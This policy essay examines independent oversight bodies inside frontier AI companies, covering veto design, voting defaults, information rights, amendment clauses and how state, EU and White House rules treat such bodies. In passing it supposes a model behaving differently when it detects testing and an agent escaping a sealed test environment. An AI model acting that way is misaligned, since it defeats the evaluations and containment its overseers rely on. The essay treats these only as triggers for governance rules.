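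Saule Omarova, a law professor at Cornell, doubts that public directors would change much while their colleagues still owed their duties to shareholders. Omarova (2017) proposes that the government hold a "golden share" in large financial firms, which would carry special powers but normally no right to dividends. In normal times, the government's directors would sit on the risk and audit committees and see internal information, and the firm might need their approval for its risk policy. After certain events, such as a bad stress test or very rapid growth in one kind of asset, they could veto any board decision and suspend executives until the danger had passed. Omarova hopes the threat of these powers would make firms behave well enough that the government seldom had to use them.

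Omarova expects critics to call the golden share a form of nationalization. She answers that the government already bears most of the risk when an insured bank fails, and that its control would be temporary. Her argument only partly applies to Anthropic, because no government guarantees its debts, though the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. The Cato Institute's *Government Shares, Even Gold Ones, Will Not Stop Bank Failures* objects that size thresholds are arbitrary, since nothing objective makes a $50 billion bank a threat to the system and a $25 billion bank harmless. Omarova would let the government judge when to step in, which helps with this problem but makes the share less predictable for investors. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) finds it unclear what she means by the "public interest". Her golden share has a stated aim, financial stability, but an AI company's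 overseers would have no measure of danger as well established as a bank's capital.

Omarova's other proposal, described in The American Prospect, is a Public Interest Council that would watch both banks and their regulators. Its independent experts would have a staff and the power to demand evidence, but could not make or enforce rules. They would report to Congress and the public. An obvious objection is that the council could only embarrass people. Omarova argues that executives and supervisors could plainly see what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank and had the tools to act, but chose not to. If so, public pressure might have done more good than more powers.

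In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal for AI companies. They want an independent supervisor inside each frontier company who can stop any action on a short, published list. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the company's board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. They accept that a company that adopted these rules alone could fall behind, so the stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed up. Until then, a company could at least publish who holds each power and who can overrule the holder.

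The proposal makes the outside body the last stage for disputes, but the draft terms let that body judge only what companies say about who is in control and give it no power to stop anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Legal form

A company can set up an internal committee, sign a contract with a separate organization or issue a share with special rights. A committee can get information most easily, but the company can disband it. A separate organization is more independent and can serve several companies. It might also pass research between them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies could break antitrust law if they shared research directly. A special share can outlast any one management team, though its power may be limited to choosing directors, as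 the Trust's is.

Schuett and colleagues favor using a contract to make the oversight body's decisions binding, but note that a company that ignores a decision faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. A company that expects to earn billions from a model might choose to pay the damages. A drafter can reduce this risk by adding a clause in which the company agrees that a court may order it to hold back the release, although judges would still have some discretion over whether to issue the order.

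A promise to give the oversight body's advice "due consideration" hardly constrains management, which can consider the advice briefly and release the model anyway.

### Appointment and removal

The history of public directors is a reason to have one party nominate overseers and another confirm them. Choosing the first members requires particular care, since they often choose their successors. Schuett and colleagues suggest a formation committee with the time and knowledge to find these first members, which is how Meta began its Oversight Board.

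A drafter could copy the removal terms that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for their outside body, where members serve three years and only a majority of the other members can remove one. This would keep the company out of removals, but a complacent majority could expel its only critic. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, and a member's decisions could never count as that reason. This would protect the critic better, but it would also protect a member who does no work, unless missing meetings counts as a reason for removal.

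A clause that allows members of an oversight body to be removed for breaking a code of conduct is a risk if the company can rewrite that code. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had fixed rights, but a new owner changed the rules on who could serve.

### Scope

The rules can list the actions the body controls, or use a general phrase such as "safety and security". Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a list with three entries:

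- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment

A list is easier to enforce, and this one covers some of the internal activity that a release veto misses. But it can go out of date, for example when companies learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. A general phrase lasts longer but leads to arguments about what it covers. A sensible compromise is to let the body add to the list and decide whether it covers a particular action.

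Omarova's design suggests another option, in which the body normally only observes but gains a veto over training and internal use after a serious incident, which could include an agent's escape from a test.

Two kinds of wording would leave the body with nothing to decide. One covers "material" decisions but lets management say which ones are material. The other sets the capability level that triggers the body's veto just above what the next model is likely to reach, so the veto never applies.

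### Decision rule

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 developers and found that only three had a board-level risk committee overseeing safety. OpenAI tied for the highest score, partly because its framework states that the board "may reverse a decision". But a board that can only reverse decisions has to notice a bad one first, and by then people may be using the model, so it matters a lot what happens when overseers do nothing.

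In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model in 14 days. Its five-member oversight body has every test result except one, which would show whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Management expects that result on day 18. Three members want to wait for it, one would release the model now, and one is undecided and will abstain. Any decision needs three votes, a majority of all the members.

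| What happens by day 14 | Silence means approval | Silence means no release |
|---|---|---|
| The members keep waiting for the result and never vote | Model released without the result | Model held |
| All five attend: 3 to wait, 1 to release, 1 abstains | Model held, because a halt gets the three votes it needs | Model held |
| One member who wants to wait is absent: 2 to wait, 1 to release, 1 abstains | Model released, because a halt gets only two votes | Model held, because approval gets only one vote |

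The default makes no difference when every member attends and votes. But with one member away and another abstaining, the developer can release the model even if the others vote 2–1 to wait. The halt would pass if the rule counted only votes cast. It would still fail under the rule Meta's Oversight Board uses, a majority of the members present, because it would need three of the four. But Meta's board also forbids members to abstain when they decide a case, so the undecided member would have had to choose.

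The default also affects how quickly the missing result arrives. If silence means approval, management has no reason to hurry the test and some reason to let it run late. Management will probably find a way to finish sooner if silence blocks the release, because each day of delay then postpones it.

Holding the model by default has a drawback too. Suppose the result arrives on day 18 and is reassuring, but two members are traveling and a third still hesitates. The company then has to hold back a safe model, perhaps for weeks, while the overseers lose nothing by the delay. The rules can deal with this by naming stand-ins for absent members and setting a deadline that starts when the body has everything it needs. If the body misses the deadline, the decision should pass to someone else, such as a designated outside expert, rather than count as an approval.

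A developer that insists on approval by default could still let any one member hold a release for seven days. In the example, that would delay the model to day 21, three days after the result is due. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar power for their supervisor, a short emergency stop that only the outside body could extend.

A few details that look like formalities can undo all this. If four of the five members must attend for a vote to count, two who favor release can stay away and prevent the others from halting it. Meta's board normally requires eight weeks' notice for meetings in person but only two days for remote ones. A body that could meet only in person, with eight weeks' notice, would miss every 14-day deadline. If members may object "within ten days of notice", management can start the ten-day period by sending an incomplete file.

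### Information, staff and budget

A right to request information is easiest for a company to grant, but overseers have to know what to ask for. A duty to report is better for emergencies. For example, the rules could give the company one day to tell the body about an escaped agent. The strongest option is direct access to incident logs and employees, including a confidential line like Stone's hotline. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could be a good contact for whistleblowers because sensitive material would go no further than necessary. They also warn that a badly run line could make things worse.

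Companies will object that wide access endangers their secrets. Omarova, writing about banks, answers that regulators already handle confidential material, and that procedures can limit who sees it and how they use it. She would also forbid a bank to do anything that limited the government directors' access, even by accident. If overseers have a right only to information that management "considers relevant", management still decides what they see.

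Companies can also hide a bad result in a long document. Stone noticed that a company needs a qualified lawyer to appear in court but can let anyone evaluate its laboratory data, so he wanted the law to define certain critical jobs and hold people liable for doing them badly. An AI company could make one named employee responsible for certifying that the oversight body's file is complete and for putting the worst results on the first page.

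The body also needs staff to read the case file, either on loan from the company or its own, who would be more independent. Meta funds its Oversight Board in advance, at about $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues wrote, which makes it hard for the company to punish a ruling by cutting the next budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay supervisors from a fund shared by several companies. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the outside body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. Smaller developers could struggle with the cost, and the researchers acknowledge that scaling the rules to a company's capabilities would reduce this problem but not remove it.

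Many contracts would offer "reasonable resources, subject to the annual budget". Management normally prepares that budget, so management could cut the oversight body's staff without changing its powers.

### Publication and amendment

Overseers can keep their decisions private, publish them after a delay or publish a short summary immediately. A delay, like the Federal Reserve's, keeps discussion frank while still letting outsiders eventually learn what was decided. For important decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues favor an immediate summary that identifies who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it. The evidence would stay confidential, and so would the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object safely.

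Naming the person who made a decision could make that person too cautious, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that reviewers should judge how the person made the decision, not its outcome, but they admit that this only reduces the problem.

Publication can give even an advisory body some influence. In Sweden, senior judges on a council called Lagrådet publish their opinion of a proposed law before parliament votes. They can't block the law, but a government that ignores them has to do so in public. An AI company's advisers would lose this influence if they could publish only with the company's consent.

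The amendment clause deserves the most scrutiny because it can be used to undo all the other rules. Requiring the body's own consent to any change protects it best, but then nobody can fix a failing body without its agreement. Requiring an outside official's consent instead avoids that problem but introduces some politics. Requiring a supermajority of owners gives little protection where insiders hold most of the votes, as at Anthropic.

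A company may want to overrule one of the oversight body's decisions without changing the rules. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the board of directors do this if the share of directors in favor at least matches the body's majority. If four of five overseers voted to stop a release, a seven-member board would need six votes to overrule them. It would need only five if the overseers had split 3–2. This makes a united body hard to overrule, but the safeguard works only if the board is independent of management. The company should also publish who ordered each override and why.

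The most dangerous sentence in the whole document may be a routine one that lets the company amend the rules "from time to time".

### Documents to ask for

An outsider judging an oversight body should ask for the documents below. Some will contain real secrets, but the company can redact the secrets and still confirm that each document exists.

1. **The document that creates the body's power**, whether a charter, trust agreement, board resolution or contract, with every amendment. Check who can change it.
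2. **The appointment and removal rules**, including any code of conduct and any limit on later jobs at the company.
3. **The list of actions the body controls**, and the rule for settling disputes about what it covers.
4. **The voting rules**, including the quorum, the majority, the deadlines and what happens if nobody votes.
5. **The information rules**, with the exceptions and a count of the requests that management refused.
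6. **The budget and staff contracts**. Check who can cut the money or dismiss the staff.
7. **A map of who can overrule whom**, up to the last person or body with a say.
8. **The decision record**, showing how often the body stopped something, how often a challenge changed a decision, and every override. If the body has never stopped anything, ask for the results of a drill in which it tried.

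## Deciding how regulators should treat embedded bodies

Unlike other outsiders, who can only ask for these documents, a regulator can demand them if it has the legal authority. It then has to decide how to treat a company whose documents look good. It might use the overseers to learn about dangers sooner. It might also leave the company alone because somebody already seems to be watching it, in which case the embedded body has replaced the regulator.

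### Regulating through a company's own rules

Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed tripartism, also describe a method called enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them:

1. The company drafts safety rules that fit its own business.
2. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Public-interest groups can comment.
3. The company's compliance staff do most of the day-to-day enforcement.
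4. If management overrules those staff, the head of compliance must report it to the regulator, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. The regulator checks that the compliance staff are independent, and can prosecute a breach of the company's rules as a breach of the law.

Braithwaite first proposed this in 1982 and acknowledged three weaknesses. Regulators would have many sets of rules to review, companies would write their rules to evade the law's purpose, and nobody could fully guarantee the compliance staff's independence. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so the number of rulebooks is a small problem. Self-serving drafting is a serious problem because a company usually knows more than any regulator about what its next model will be able to do.

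In meta-regulation, the regulator checks whether a company's own system for finding and fixing problems works, rather than approving each rule. Some decent evidence suggests that a light version can help. In the 1990s, 14 US states made factories plan how to cut their use or release of toxic chemicals, mostly without making them carry out the plans. Lori Bennear (2007) compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those under such laws reduced their releases more than the others. However, the plants reported their own releases. AI companies also have no measure of how dangerous a model is that compares to a factory weighing its chemicals.

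Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation would require different things of an embedded body. Under enforced self-regulation, it would do the job of the head of compliance, so it would need the power to give management orders and a legal duty to tell the regulator when management disobeyed. OpenAI's Committee has much of that power, but as far as outsiders know, neither it nor Anthropic's Trust has that duty. Under meta-regulation, the embedded body would be one of the controls the regulator inspects, so it would have to keep records of what it asked for, what management refused and what happened next. The regulator could also run a drill by giving a junior engineer an invented warning and timing how long it takes to reach the overseers.

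### What overseers could do for a regulator

Companies often use a model internally for months before releasing it, so insiders can learn of a problem long before any outsider. Overseers can also explain to a regulator what a strange test result means and which executive to call about it. But this helps regulators only if overseers tell them what they know. The public-interest directors at India's National Stock Exchange, for example, knew about serious misconduct and did not tell the regulator that had approved them.

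An embedded body can also make a vague duty easier to enforce. A judge would struggle to decide whether a company had been careful enough with a new model, but could easily tell whether it had released the model without a required approval. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general work partly this way.

The best-known example of private oversight that works alongside a regulator is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. INPO reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO is called *Hostages of Each Other*, because another bad accident at any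 plant could have ruined all the companies.

Pressure from other companies was not always enough. INPO complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and in early 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The owner took INPO's advice much more seriously once the NRC had acted.

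US reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s than at the start. It's hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed for years.

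INPO is an industry body, not an embedded one, and AI companies would find it harder to copy than the nuclear example suggests. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies and could pass the cost of safety on to customers, so they lost little by helping one another. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and staff. INPO also kept its reports secret, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold its copies from a public-interest group that had sued for them. A regulator that relies on overseers' candor may have to accept similar secrecy, and the public would then have to trust both the regulator and the overseers.

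### Compliance for show

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2003) called internal controls "cosmetic compliance" when they improve a company's legal position more than its conduct. Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines had allowed judges to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective program for preventing and detecting crime. Krawiec argued that courts can't easily tell an effective program from one that only looks effective, so companies have reason to choose whichever is cheaper. The result is too little deterrence and a lot of spending on codes and training that may achieve nothing.

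Krawiec relied mostly on the weakness of other people's evidence that these programs worked. That is limited support for concluding that they don't, since a good program may uncover more misconduct and make a company look worse. But the argument about incentives applies directly to AI. If a law went easier on companies with a safety committee, every company would have one within a year, and the regulator would have to work out which committees mattered.

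The chemical industry offers a better test. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US industry's trade association made its members adopt a code of good practice called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, adjusting for size and type of business. Members of the program improved no faster than other companies, and probably more slowly. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the program's reputation without following the code.

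The comparison is imperfect because companies that joined differed from those that didn't, but a later study with a stronger method reached a harsher conclusion. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by other companies. But the same researchers found that the program had reduced accidents by about two-thirds.

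A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, regulators can trust a company's own controls more when the company would bear the loss itself. An AI company has good reason to stop a model that leaks its customers' data, but less reason to hold back a profitable model with a small chance of catastrophe. Companies set up embedded bodies for this second case, which is also where regulators should be slowest to defer to those bodies.

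### Do private rules weaken support for public ones?

A private rule that does some good could still leave people less safe if it reduced their support for a law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They varied what people learned about companies' voluntary environmental programs and then measured support for stricter government rules. Fairly modest programs reduced that support in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined.

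A reduction in support for a law isn't always bad, because a voluntary rule may achieve much of what the law would at a lower cost. Whether people end up safer depends on how much danger each would remove and how much the voluntary rule lowers the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would remove 80% of some danger and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected reduction of 32%. Companies then adopt a voluntary rule that removes 10% of the danger, and the law's chance of passing drops to 25%. If the voluntary rule adds nothing once the law passes, the expected reduction falls to 27.5%. In this invented example, the voluntary rule would have to remove at least 16% of the danger to make up for the law's lower chance of passing.

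These were survey experiments about the environment. They can't show how long the effect lasts once opponents respond, or whether it would change a legislative vote. An oversight body may reassure people less than a promise to cut pollution does, or more if its members are famous. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a safety committee.

Lawmakers can also model public rules on companies' voluntary ones, as the California Legislature did in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Lawmakers noted in the bill that major AI developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice. They said that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough, so they made reporting compulsory.

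### How developers have used their own governance in lobbying

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, partly on the ground that the law would formalize what it and other frontier companies already did, such as publishing a safety policy. A company that helps turn its own practice into law has to change little to comply, and the law may burden competitors who do less. SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral commitments to pause five months after the endorsement.

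In August 2025, OpenAI urged California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California agreed to much less. It doesn't accept a company's private agreement with an agency. A developer can comply by meeting federal standards instead, but only if a state office has designated them and their incident-reporting rules are at least about as strict as California's.

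Developers also try to write the law themselves. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But there is no well-known case of Anthropic or OpenAI arguing that the Trust or the Committee made a law unnecessary. They have relied more on their safety policies and their work with government testers.

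The White House has come closer to making that argument for them. When six companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president had resisted new safety rules before anyone signed, so although the accord appears to have displaced regulation, it may have given the administration a reason for a choice it had already made.

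### What the current rules require

Three US states have laws on frontier AI. The European code and the White House accord are voluntary, but the code helps companies show that they comply with a binding law.

| Rule | What it asks of internal governance | Credit for an embedded body | Standard for overseers' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe governance practices and follow them; share anonymous staff warnings with directors | None | None |
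| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | None | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | None | None, though it has one for auditors |
| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for overseeing the gravest risks, and provide resources | A board committee or independent body can satisfy the oversight requirement | Undefined |
| White House accord | A board committee that receives reports and makes sure problems get fixed | The accord calls for one, but gives nothing in return | Undefined |

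California's SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation without the approval stage. It applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it, but no official can reject a weak one. The framework must describe the developer's "internal governance practices", which could mean a powerful committee or a single executive using a checklist. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) finds that the law only partly or vaguely meets principles that include governance and accountability.

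An earlier draft of the law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version does not require them. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

SB 53 could still give an embedded body some legal backing. If OpenAI's framework required the Committee's approval before releasing any model rated Critical, a release without it would violate the framework, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is very little money for a frontier company, though a public lawsuit might hurt more. But a company can reduce this risk by keeping its framework vague, so the law slightly discourages the clear rules an embedded body needs.

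SB 53 also does not provide for overseers who are not directors of the company. Developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's trustees are neither, so the law gives them no right to see the reports. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and to see them would probably have to rely on Kolter's contractual right to directors' papers. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on serious safety risks, so a trustee, an outside director or a METR evaluator who warned the state would need protection from another source.

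New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template. New York has one useful addition, an office for frontier AI in the department that regulates its banks and insurers. Those regulators have long experience of questioning boards, though the act doesn't require a developer's board to have any particular structure.

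Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, comes closest to meta-regulation. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the framework rules. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

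That assessment could reveal a good deal about an embedded body. If a framework gave the Committee a role, an auditor could check whether management briefed and obeyed it. But the act doesn't mention trusts or board committees, so an auditor could reasonably look no further than the head of safety.

Under Illinois's definition of independence, the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. METR's free use of companies' models might raise a question under this rule, and Accenture's business of helping clients adopt Claude might raise a harder one. Nobody has to check for such conflicts among the directors who oversee safety, and several of those at OpenAI run companies that are its customers.

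The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Companies can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, companies assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them and checking the work. A company is presumed to meet the oversight part if it gives the job to a committee of its supervisory board or to a "suitable independent body", such as a council. Only this one of the five rules gives legal credit for anything like an embedded body. The credit is narrow, because the company must still assess its models and reduce their risks. It is also easy to earn, because the code calls for enough staff, money, information and computing power but doesn't define "independent"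 or require a release veto. OpenAI's Committee fits the description well. Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk fits better than the Trust, whose main job is to choose directors.

### The accord's board committee

The White House accord requires more of boards than any of the state laws, but companies can ignore it without penalty. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models, to empower an internal team that checks the monitoring, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures the company fixes the problems they find.

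This design fits the evidence from banks, where risk officers who reported to the board seemed to help more than a committee alone. But the accord doesn't give the committee the power to stop a release, and it lets each company decide who counts as independent.

The first deadlines came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

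- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, it is to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The board meeting is the only item the companies merely aim for. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor had barely started and its committee had never met.

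The existing bodies don't fit the accord well. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, so the Trust can't be the committee. OpenAI's Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and most of its members are also directors of the company it would review. Both companies could point to a body that roughly qualifies, so the administration has reason to publish a definition of independence before January 31.

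The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law. Regular meetings could grow into something like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The signatories would still lack an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant whose owner ignores everyone else.

### Using overseers without depending on them

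For now, regulators shouldn't reduce a company's outside duties because it has an embedded body. The public record of the Trust and the Committee is too thin to show how much risk either one removes, and a reduction would encourage imitations. If a regulator later wants to offer one, it could start with something small, such as fewer routine inspections, and only for companies whose overseers have performed well in a drill. It should be able to withdraw the reduction after a failure.

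Changing what developers must disclose would take little effort and would help immediately. Rules could require every framework to identify who can stop a release, who can overrule that person or body, and who chose them. A developer with no such body would have to write "nobody". Companies could then no longer lower their legal risk by staying silent.

A duty to report overrides matters more. If management releases a model against the overseers' decision, or if anyone removes an overseer or changes the body's powers, the overseers should have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, the time Illinois allows for reporting a critical safety incident. They would need the same protection from retaliation as employees, and would need to receive the same quarterly warnings from staff as directors. Limiting the duty to overrides and serious incidents would keep ordinary disagreements private, so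 executives could still speak freely.

Independence is harder to legislate because a detailed standard could fix one design in law before anyone knows which works, and a company that already has an embedded body might close it rather than rebuild it. Applying Illinois's rule for auditors would be a modest start, since it would bar overseers with a financial interest in the developer without telling the company how to organize its board. A regulator can go further with a company it accuses of breaking earlier promises, as the FTC did when it ordered Facebook to create a privacy committee.

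Illinois could also require an independent board committee to hire the auditor, a choice the act leaves to the developer, and to receive the full report before management comments on it. The state would still get its own copy if the committee failed to act on the report.
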